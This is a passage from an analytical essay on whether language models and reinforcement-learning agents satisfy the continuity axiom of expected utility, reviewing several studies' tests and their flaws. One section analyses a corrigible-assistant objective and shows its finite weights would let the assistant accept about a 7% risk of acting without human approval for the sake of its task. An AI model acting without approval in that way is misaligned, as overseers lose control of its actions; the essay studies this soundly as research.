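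Similarly, the model in the fear condition rejected every coin toss in a set where the possible gain and loss each ranged from $5 to $14, so its choices put no upper limit on how heavily it weighed losses. To draw a line on their chart anyway, Tak and colleagues set the weight slightly above the largest ratio of gain to loss that the model had refused. The most favourable toss offered a $14 gain against a $5 loss, a ratio of 2.8, so weighing losses about three times as heavily as gains would explain every refusal.

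One answer to a moral question is harder to explain in this way. When told to act afraid, Qwen3 chose to save one life for certain rather than take a gamble with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. Its written reasoning mentioned a fear of saving nobody, although the gamble saves at least three people. A certainty bonus can lead to the same kind of mistake, as with the agent that prefers a sure $0 to a free 10% chance of $100. However, this is a single output, and the reasoning suggests that the model was working out what a frightened person would say.

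### A path between two portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave non-thinking models a perfect score for continuity. They asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Each question gave the portfolios' expected returns and their standard deviations, which measure how far returns typically stray from the average. Seven models have public weights, so Buchanan and Foster could read off the exact probability of each letter. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

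They used log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probabilities of choosing each of two portfolios. Log odds of zero mean the model is equally likely to choose either. For the continuity test, they took three portfolios that the model ranked as best, middle and worst, and moved in a straight line from the worst to the best, changing the return and the standard deviation together. At several points along the line, the model chose between the portfolio there and the middle one. It passed if the log odds favoured the middle portfolio at one or more points and the portfolio on the line at one or more others.

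All twelve models scored 1.000 in this test. Each of the seven models with public weights answered 660 questions, including repeats with the options in reverse order. When Buchanan and Foster reworded the question in two other ways for these seven models, only one of the fourteen new scores was lower, at 0.975.

The score is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only lines where the model had already ranked one end above the middle portfolio and the other below it. The log odds had to change sign somewhere along each line, and the model passed if the change fell between two of the tested points, however abrupt it was. Buchanan and Foster describe the models as responding smoothly to gradual changes in return and risk, but a model can get a perfect score without responding smoothly.

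Even an agent with lexicographic preferences can pass. Suppose it always takes the portfolio with the lower standard deviation and uses the return only to break ties. The worst portfolio has a return of 2% and a standard deviation of 50%, the middle one 5% and 30%, and the best one 10% and 10%. In the first half of the line from the worst portfolio to the best, the standard deviation is above 30%, so the agent takes the middle portfolio. At the halfway point, both standard deviations are 30%, so the agent takes the portfolio on the line for its 6% return, and it keeps choosing the line after that. The agent passes because its choice changes in the middle of the line, even though it is never indifferent.

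The test can detect a jump at the end of a line. Buchanan and Foster asked about the end points to establish the ranking, but their score uses only the points in between. An agent that switched only on reaching the best portfolio would therefore fail, but so would an agent with continuous preferences whose point of indifference lay between the last intermediate point and the end. In a model they had trained further, two lines failed in a way that fits either explanation.

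Random errors also affect the two tests in opposite ways. In Tak and colleagues' test, one stray answer adds switches and lowers the score. In Buchanan and Foster's, a stray result usually makes it easier to pass, because the model needs only one point on each side of zero. The closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each tested choice 25 times. A model with a 40% chance of picking an option in each answer will pick it in a majority of 25 answers about 15% of the time.

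### Why the path is not a gamble between its ends

Buchanan and Foster's line has a further problem, which is that its points aren't mixtures in the sense of the axiom. Take the best and worst portfolios from the example. Halfway along the line, the return is 6% and the standard deviation is 30%. A coin toss between the two portfolios also has an expected return of 6%, but its standard deviation is larger:

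variance = ½ × 10² + ½ × 50² + ¼ × (10 − 2)² = 1,316

standard deviation = √1,316 ≈ 36.3

The last term in the first line reflects the uncertainty about which portfolio, and so which average return, the investor gets. A risk-averse model should therefore rank the coin toss below the portfolio halfway along the line.

The point on the line where an agent is indifferent can differ a lot from its indifference probability. Suppose the middle portfolio is the one halfway along the line, with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 30%. Any agent is then indifferent at the halfway point, because the two options there are identical. But Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much each model dislikes risk, and their estimate for Google's Gemma 4 implies an indifference probability of about 60%. That is the chance of getting the best portfolio rather than the worst at which Gemma 4 would find the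 gamble as good as the middle portfolio.

Entering the correct standard deviation of the mixture would fix this, but the format would still hide the outcomes that matter most for the axiom. Consider two investments:

- The first has a 1% chance of losing everything and otherwise returns about 11.1%.
- The second returns either about 21% or about −1%, depending on a coin toss.

Both have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of about 11%, so a model would get the same description of each. The ruin-averse investor would refuse the first in favour of almost any safe alternative but might accept the second, so questions that don't mention ruin can't detect a refusal to risk it.

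The format may also explain why the two studies disagree about non-thinking models. Both tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Tak and colleagues found that non-thinking models often hardly responded to average payouts, whereas Buchanan and Foster could predict most of the variation in Qwen3's log odds from return and risk. Buchanan and Foster's questions state the average return, but in Tak and colleagues' gambles the model has to work it out. Log odds can also show a tendency too weak to change the model's answer.

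### When the order of the options decides

Continuity requires a point of indifference, and it isn't obvious how to recognise indifference in a language model. Buchanan and Foster offered each model pairs of identical portfolios labelled with letters. On average, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave more than 99.9% of its probability to one of the two letters, though neither portfolio was better.

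To correct for this, they asked each question again with the portfolios swapped and took half the difference between the two log odds in favour of option A. Suppose these log odds are 3 when a portfolio is listed as A and 1 when the same portfolio is listed as B, so the model picks the portfolio 95% of the time when it is option A and 27% of the time when it is option B. The corrected log odds in favour of that portfolio are (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which suggests a mild preference.

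The correction makes little difference when one portfolio is clearly better. Position never decided the answer in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. When a model had to trade return against risk, it chose the same position in both orders 14% of the time. It did so 42% of the time when the portfolios were designed to be equally good. Position therefore matters most near the point of indifference, which researchers try to locate when they test continuity.

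Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that this behaviour is how models express indifference when they aren't allowed to say so. A model with no preference must still answer, and it can do so by always choosing "A". GPT-4o tended towards A in such cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which made these answers count as a 50–50 split, and the utilities they fitted then predicted other choices much better.

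If they are right, models are indifferent over a range of odds. The width of that range is roughly Buchanan and Foster's estimate of position bias divided by their estimate of how strongly a model responds to return. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, being listed first had about the same effect as 4.5 percentage points of expected return. A model indifferent over such a wide range easily satisfies the exact-indifference version of continuity, but it violates independence because small improvements in the odds leave it indifferent.

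It is unclear whether reasoning helps. Tak and colleagues counted it as a violation of completeness when a model changed its answer after the options were reordered, and thinking models did better overall on the axioms they tested. Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and the position bias grew in all four. With reasoning, being listed first was worth about 14 percentage points of return to Llama 3.1. The results may differ because Tak and colleagues used models trained to reason at length, while Buchanan and Foster asked ordinary models to explain themselves. Buchanan and Foster didn't repeat the continuity test with reasoning, so the perfect scores they reported on it apply only to immediate answers.

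### Comparing continuity with the other scores

Buchanan and Foster report that continuity held perfectly, while "independence of irrelevant alternatives" was the weakest of their six conditions, with scores from 0.122 to 0.920. This condition requires that adding a third portfolio that is worse than the other two doesn't change the odds between them. Despite its name, it is different from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which they didn't test.

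The two scores also differ in that continuity depends only on the sign of the log odds, with a model either passing or failing on each line, while any change in the log odds lowers the score for irrelevant alternatives. On the latter, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920 means they changed by about 17%.

This puts models with strong preferences at a disadvantage. The second column of the table shows how much one percentage point of expected return changes each model's log odds. The last column uses that figure to convert the score for irrelevant alternatives into an approximate change in percentage points of return:

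| Model | Change in log odds per point of return | Score for irrelevant alternatives | Approximate disturbance, in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.48 | 0.122 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.63 | 0.322 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.31 | 0.644 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.25 | 0.327 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.16 | 0.763 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.10 | 0.824 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.04 | 0.920 | 4.2 |

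Gemma 4 has the worst score but the smallest disturbance relative to how strongly returns affect its choices. The conversion is rough, because it treats an average score as if it came from a single comparison, but it suggests that much of the contrast between perfect continuity and poor handling of irrelevant alternatives comes from how Buchanan and Foster calculated the two scores.

### Utilities fitted to gambles

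Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models value gambles at their expected utility, but didn't test continuity separately. A model that valued gambles exactly this way would satisfy the axiom. They collected choices from 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier, between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes such as "You receive a kayak". They fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming that it varies randomly around an average. Under this assumption, the further apart two averages are relative to the variation, the more reliably the model picks the outcome with the higher average.

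They fitted utilities to gambles in the same way, from the model's choices, and compared each gamble's utility with the average utility of its outcomes. Some gambles stated the odds, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In others, the model had to estimate them. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the utilities of individual candidates winning. The gap between a gamble's utility and the average for its outcomes was smaller in more capable models. For gambles without stated odds, the correlation between this gap and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about −0.68.

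This is evidence that more capable models treat gambles more like expected-utility maximisers do. Andrews's summary that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility is too strong for continuity, because Mazeika and colleagues report an average error over many gambles. A model that refused every risk of ruin but otherwise chose like an expected-utility maximiser would have a low average error if few of the gambles involved ruin.

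Even a large error on a gamble with ruin wouldn't show that the model violates continuity. Suppose the fitted utilities are 2 for $30, 1 for $20 and −2 for ruin, and the random variation in the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 1. A gamble with a 99% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of ruin then has an expected utility of 1.96, so the model should prefer it to a sure $20. If the model refuses the gamble, it may be refusing any risk of ruin, or the fitted utility of ruin may be too high. If the utility of ruin were below −98, the sure $20 would have the higher expected utility.

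Choices between sure outcomes can't settle which explanation is right. If ruin has a utility of −2, the model would choose $20 over ruin 99.9% of the time, and would have a 97% chance of doing so in all of 20 answers. If ruin has a utility of −98, it would practically always do so. The two utilities would almost certainly produce the same data, although they imply very different attitudes to small risks of ruin. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary the chance of ruin and see whether the model ever accepts a gamble that includes it.

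### Testing a model with catastrophic outcomes

Neither of the two continuity tests includes anything close to the cases that make philosophers doubt the axiom. The worst outcome is $10 in one test and a volatile, low-return investment in the other. Both tests also omit the most capable recent systems. Buchanan and Foster tested only non-thinking models available in June 2026, and two of their five closed models were versions of GPT-4o from 2024.

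Mazeika and colleagues' list of outcomes includes the three needed for a harder test: receiving $500,000, receiving $10, and an asteroid impact that causes global devastation. An experimenter could offer a model either $10 for certain or $500,000 with a small chance of the asteroid impact, and reduce that chance by a factor of ten each time the model chose the $10.

A refusal is not very informative unless the chance of impact is extremely small. If the asteroid killed all 8 billion people and the model valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. An expected-utility maximiser with these values would refuse the $500,000 until the chance of impact fell below about 6 in a trillion. A refusal at one in a million is therefore consistent with continuity. A refusal at one in a quadrillion would mean that the model either violated continuity or treated the asteroid as thousands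 of times worse than an $80 quadrillion loss.

A model that never accepts the gamble might instead be unable to compare the options. Given a choice between a sure $10 and $500,000 with a tiny risk of catastrophe, it might choose the $10 because it has to answer. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which develops a method for checking whether choices fit the theory and applies it to a language model, points out that choices between pairs often don't reveal which axiom has failed. The philosopher Isaac Levi, for example, explained Allais's results without giving up independence, by supposing that people can't fully compare the options. Allowing the answer "I can't compare these" would help to distinguish an inability to compare from a firm refusal. Tak and colleagues counted such answers as violations of completeness.

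The answers would also be hypothetical, as people's are when experimenters ask them about death. But a language model's answers are hypothetical even for small sums. When Tak and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote that it couldn't receive money and had no preferences, and that "Indifferent" was probably the correct answer. It also raised the possibility that the user was testing it, then chose the $30.

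Tests of continuity could make the stakes more real by using Wang and colleagues' method, in which models have to carry out the tasks they choose. A model might choose between alphabetising a list of 100 words and a gamble that gives it either 10 words or 10,000, and then have to do the resulting task. The stakes would still be limited, because even the longest list is much less bad than an asteroid strike.

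## Does training produce agents that satisfy the axiom?

Reinforcement learning gives an agent's choices real consequences, because each step of a task earns the agent a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its expected total:

expected total = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that maximised this total exactly would be an expected-utility maximiser with total reward as its utility. Pitis proved in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the resulting preferences satisfy the standard axioms if γ is fixed below 1, or if γ is 1 and the task ends.

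Suppose the three possible results are a single reward of 1, no reward, and a reward of −1 at every step forever. If γ is 0.99, the endless loss is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. The agent will therefore prefer a gamble between the reward of 1 and the endless loss to the certainty of no reward if the chance of the loss is below 1 in 101.

Training can discourage an agent from refusing the gamble even though no money pump can turn the refusal into a certain loss. At a 0.1% risk, refusing earns a reward of 0, whereas accepting earns 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100 = 0.899 on average. But the pressure to accept depends on how often the choice comes up. If only one training choice in 1,000 involves such a gamble, refusing lowers the average reward by less than 0.001 per choice, so training could easily fail to correct it.

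### What a single reward assumes

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals this is true of. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over gambles whose outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions.

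The four axioms of expected utility theory give each history a utility. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, under which putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t). They prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if rewards and discount factors exist such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. Without the fifth axiom, one can still define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, though this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Without continuity, there may be no single utility to measure the change in. A designer therefore can't express the ruin-averse investor's goal as a sum of finite rewards over finite histories, even if the reward takes the whole past into account.

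Continuity can still fail for an agent that runs forever. Bowling and colleagues rank one way of acting above another if its expected total eventually moves ahead and stays there. If the three results from before are not discounted, a gamble with probability p of the endless loss has an expected total of (1 − p) − pn after n steps. For any p above zero, this total eventually falls below zero and stays there, so the agent refuses the gamble. It takes the reward of 1 only when p is zero, as the ruin-averse investor would. An ordinary reward at each step therefore guarantees continuity only if the endless totals are also finite.

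### Separate rewards for safety and the task

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* replaces the single reward with a list, as Hausner's theorem suggests. Shakerinava and colleagues show that an agent like the ruin-averse investor, which satisfies continuity among safe outcomes, needs only two entries, one for safety and one for reward. The reward entry changes with each step as follows:

reward(t followed by h) = (probability that h stays safe) × r(t) + γ(t) × reward(h)

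Suppose an agent earns 10 at one step. The rest of the history has a 90% chance of staying safe and is worth 5 if it does. Without discounting, the reward entry is 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5. The 10 counts as only 9 because a later disaster cancels everything the agent earned before it.

In one example, an agent moves between coloured squares, some of which carry a 10% chance of disaster. From the green square, it goes left because that is safer, even though there is a high reward on the right. From the red square, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. Under mild conditions, an agent that puts safety before reward in this way always has a policy that is best from every starting point and needs no randomness or memory. The same is true in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the existence of such a policy doesn't depend on continuity.

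Another common method maximises reward subject to a limit on risk. Bowling and colleagues show that this can violate both continuity and independence. Suppose an agent maximises its average payout but ranks every gamble with more than a 1% risk of ruin below all the others. It prefers a gamble with a 99% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of ruin to a sure $20. As soon as the risk of ruin exceeds 1%, it prefers the $20, so no level of risk makes it indifferent between the two.

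Algorithms for lexicographic rewards have existed since at least 1998. In 2022, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues published a family of these algorithms, with convergence proofs and tests on standard problems. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* offers no new algorithm and describes lexicographic optimisation as still challenging.

Giving safety strict priority is difficult for a learning agent because it has to estimate risks, and estimates rarely tie. Suppose two routes each carry a 10% risk of disaster, and the agent tries each 1,000 times. The two counts of disasters will match only about 3% of the time. The rest of the time, an agent that strictly ranked safety first would take whichever route had produced fewer disasters, even if the other offered far more reward. One algorithm from 2015 avoids this by allowing some slack on each objective, but the agent then no longer gives safety strict priority.

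### A lexicographic order made of finite weights

Some proposals that use the word "lexicographic" keep a single scale. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, describes an assistant that people can correct or switch off. It gets separate scores for deferring to humans, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi says that these are combined lexicographically, but the formula is a weighted sum:

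U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The weights are finite and decrease from deference to the task. An agent that maximises the expected value of the weighted sum satisfies the continuity axiom.

If the task score lies between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can meet Nayebi's conditions for a single round. The deference score is 1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts without it. Consider three outcomes that are equal on the other three scores, which are left out of the totals:

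| Outcome | Deference | Task | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, task goes well | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Waits, nothing gained | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Acts without approval, task goes well | −1 | 1 | −6 |

The assistant is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble on the other two when the best outcome has a 13/14 chance, or about 93%. It would therefore accept up to about a 7% risk of acting without approval for the sake of the task, while a truly lexicographic assistant would accept no such risk.

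This doesn't affect Nayebi's proof for a single round, where the assistant directly controls whether it waits and the weights always favour waiting. Finite weights are a bigger problem in longer interactions, where later rewards add up. His theorem for that case assumes that each safety margin is larger than a bound on what later steps can contribute. But the smallest margin is less than α₄, and the bound is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), because the first four weights are all at least α₄. The assumption can therefore hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, meaning that a reward loses more than eight-ninths of its value when delayed by one step. In practice, values of 0.9 or more are common. Scaling up all the weights doesn't help, because the margins and the bound grow together.

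### From the objective to the network

These results describe objectives, but a trained agent only approximates its objective. The agent is usually a neural network, which turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. In standard networks, a small enough change in the inputs changes the outputs only slightly.

This smoothness favours continuity if the network receives probabilities as numbers and gives each option a score. Suppose it scores a sure $30 above a sure $20. Adding a small enough risk of ruin to the $30 changes its score only slightly, so it still scores higher than the $20. The network therefore can't copy the ruin-averse investor exactly, however long it trains. If the $20 scores higher at some larger risk, the two scores must be equal at some risk in between, which gives an indifference probability. The network's top choice jumps at that point,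 as an exact expected-utility maximiser's would.

The guarantee still allows the scores to change so steeply that the indifference probability is 99.9999999%. It can also fail if a designer tells the network through a separate input whether an outcome is certain, because the network could then learn a certainty bonus that makes its scores jump at 100%.

Rounding matters too. Buchanan and Foster trained in bf16, a 16-bit number format whose values just below 100% are about 0.4 percentage points apart, so a 99.9% chance of $30 is rounded to 100%. The format can store a 0.1% chance of ruin quite accurately because its values are much closer together near zero. Whether the network can detect the risk may therefore depend on which of the two probabilities it receives.

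Smoothness doesn't guarantee that a language model satisfies the axiom if it reads probabilities as text. The model converts "99.9%" and "100%" into different sequences of symbols, and its input doesn't change gradually from one to the other. It could learn to refuse any option whose description mentions a chance of ruin, however small.

A language model's training reward is also usually unrelated to the money in a question about gambles. Developers may reward the model for answers that people approve of. A model that maximises expected approval satisfies continuity for gambles over approval, but it need not do so for gambles over dollars. If people approve of answers that refuse to accept any risk of extinction, however small, in exchange for a dollar, the model can maximise its reward by giving answers that violate the axiom.

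### Learning a gamble from its results

Many agents never see a stated probability and have to learn what a gamble is like by playing it. Suppose an agent can take a sure $20 or a gamble that usually pays $30 but sometimes loses $2,000. It plays the gamble 100 times, then chooses whichever option has paid more on average. If it knew the odds, it would be indifferent between the two options when the chance of losing $2,000 was about 0.5%.

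A record with no losses averages $30, so the agent takes the gamble. A single loss lowers the average to $9.70, so it takes the $20. Its choice depends only on whether it has ever seen a loss:

| True risk of the loss | Agents that never see it in 100 plays | Better choice on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | sure $20 |
| 1% | 37% | sure $20 |
| 0.1% | 90% | gamble |
| 0.01% | 99% | gamble |

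At a 1% risk, 37% of agents wrongly accept the gamble, and at a 0.1% risk, about 10% wrongly refuse it. No agent is indifferent, because no record of 100 plays can average exactly $20. An observer could mistake this lack of indifference for a violation of continuity, even though the agents' goal, a higher average payout, satisfies the axiom.

An agent that refused any risk of losing $2,000 would make the same choices as one that maximises its average payout if it assumed that losses it had never seen were impossible. An experimenter could tell the two apart by letting each play 10,000 times at a 0.1% risk of the loss, so that each saw about ten losses. The maximiser would then accept the gamble, which pays about $28 on average, and the other agent would refuse it.

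More experience doesn't help if the agent stops gambling after a bad result. An agent choosing freely at a one-in-a-million risk might lose on its tenth play. The gamble's record would then be so poor that the agent would always take the sure $20 and never learn how rare the loss was. It would look as if it refused to take any risk at all. Training algorithms often make agents try apparently worse options for this reason, but correcting an estimate of such a small risk would take a very large number of tries.

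Stating the odds doesn't remove the problem if extreme odds rarely come up in training. If a designer draws each gamble's risk uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, only about 1 in 1,000 gambles has a risk below 0.1%, and it takes a million gambles, on average, to get one with a risk below one in a million. The agent's choices at such odds then depend on how it generalises from much larger risks. Testing the agent on gambles drawn the same way would rarely check those choices.

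### Training a risk attitude into a language model

Buchanan and Foster gave a language model a particular attitude to risk by further training, known as fine-tuning. They trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on choices between portfolios, using the target utility

V = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

where both figures are in per cent and a larger β means more dislike of risk. One version had a target of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and the other had a target of 0.0045. The untrained model's estimated β was about 0.009. To reduce the standard deviation of a portfolio with a 10% return from 30% to 10%, an agent with that value would give up about 8 percentage points of return. At β = 0.0045 it would give up about 4 points, and at 0.0001 less than a tenth of a point.

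For each pair of portfolios, Buchanan and Foster calculated the log odds that the target utility implied and adjusted the model to bring its log odds closer to them. The training set for the more risk-averse version included about 2,000 pairs from a grid, 2,000 in which one portfolio was clearly better, and 2,000 in which the two were equally good. For the almost risk-neutral version, they doubled the last group. Training took less than an hour for the risk-averse version and two and a half hours for the other.

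On portfolio pairs that they had left out of training, the estimated values of β were very close to the targets:

| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error | Variation in log odds explained | Continuity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 99.9% | 0.933 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 99.4% | 1.000 |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three standard errors from its estimate. The misses are small in practical terms, at 13% and about 1%. The result shows that a developer can train a model to have a particular attitude to ordinary investment risk.

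A model that matched the target utility V exactly would satisfy continuity. A mixture of two portfolios has an expected return equal to the probability-weighted average of their expected returns, and the same holds for the expected squared return. V is therefore an expected utility, even for the true mixtures that Buchanan and Foster's continuity test left out.

The continuity scores are weak evidence that training produces continuity by itself, because the training objective penalized failing the continuity test on sample lines between portfolios. Even with this penalty, the almost risk-neutral version scored slightly below the 0.967 reached with an earlier, simpler objective.

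Buchanan and Foster also trained the almost risk-neutral version to have stronger preferences by multiplying all the target log odds by 2 or by 4. The continuity score fell to 0.740 and 0.783, respectively. Multiplying log odds doesn't change where they are zero, so the target preferences kept the same points of indifference. The target satisfies the axiom in all three cases, so the lower scores must come from imperfect training or the limits of the test.

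The training portfolios had expected returns of 2% to 26% and standard deviations of 10% to 80%, and none mentioned ruin, so the trained models could have any attitude to a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. To give a model a definite attitude to such gambles, a developer would have to train it on them and then test it on smaller risks than those in training.

### How close other experiments come

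The forum post *Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies?* raises the question of when reinforcement-learning agents' choices fit the axioms of expected utility theory, but reports no tests. Experiments on risk with trained agents have mostly compared agents with different built-in attitudes to risk.

In *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk*, Velez (2026) trained agents to cross a grid beside a cliff while wind randomly pushed them towards the edge. Paths further from the cliff were safer but longer. Some agents learned through REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that maximises expected reward. Others maximised a value based on prospect theory, a model of human choice that gives extra weight to losses and to small probabilities. With Velez's settings, a 1% chance of a loss is weighted as if it were about 4%, but the weighting curve has no jumps, so maximising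 this value still satisfies continuity for simple gambles.

In one experiment, agents lost 1 point for each step and 30 for a fall, and the wind blew 10% of the time. The REINFORCE agents took the middle path 57% of the time, and the prospect-theory agents took the safest path 79% of the time. Unless two paths were almost equally good or the wind changed the agents' routes, an agent that exactly maximised expected reward would have taken the same path every time. The REINFORCE agents' 57% therefore suggests that training on expected reward doesn't always produce a policy that maximises it.

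Velez didn't test continuity. Each of the three experiments used a single wind probability, and the rewards and grid size also changed between experiments, so the results can't show where an agent would switch paths. One could test this by keeping everything else fixed and lowering the wind probability from 10% to one in a million. Since a step loses the agent 1 point and a fall loses it 30, an agent that maximised expected reward would accept up to about a 3% higher risk of falling to save a step. An agent that still took the longest path at the lowest wind probability would be treating a fall as far worse than its training reward implied.

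*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates learning agents playing simple two-player games. It models AI systems as expected-utility maximisers and humans as following prospect theory. The simulations show how these two types interact, but can't show which type an AI system belongs to.

A system that learns from human choices might inherit people's violations of the axioms. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.5 thirteen choices a person had made between gambles and asked it to predict thirteen more. The examples were in the prompt, and the model received no further training. Across 267 people, it predicted 74% of choices correctly, compared with 71% when it was given the person's written instructions instead. Its predictions were less accurate for people who more often showed Allais-type patterns,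 which violate independence.

Ellis and Huang chose some of their gambles to reveal those patterns, but none to test continuity. Even a perfect imitator would need examples of how a person responds to extreme risks, and choices over modest sums of money can't supply them.
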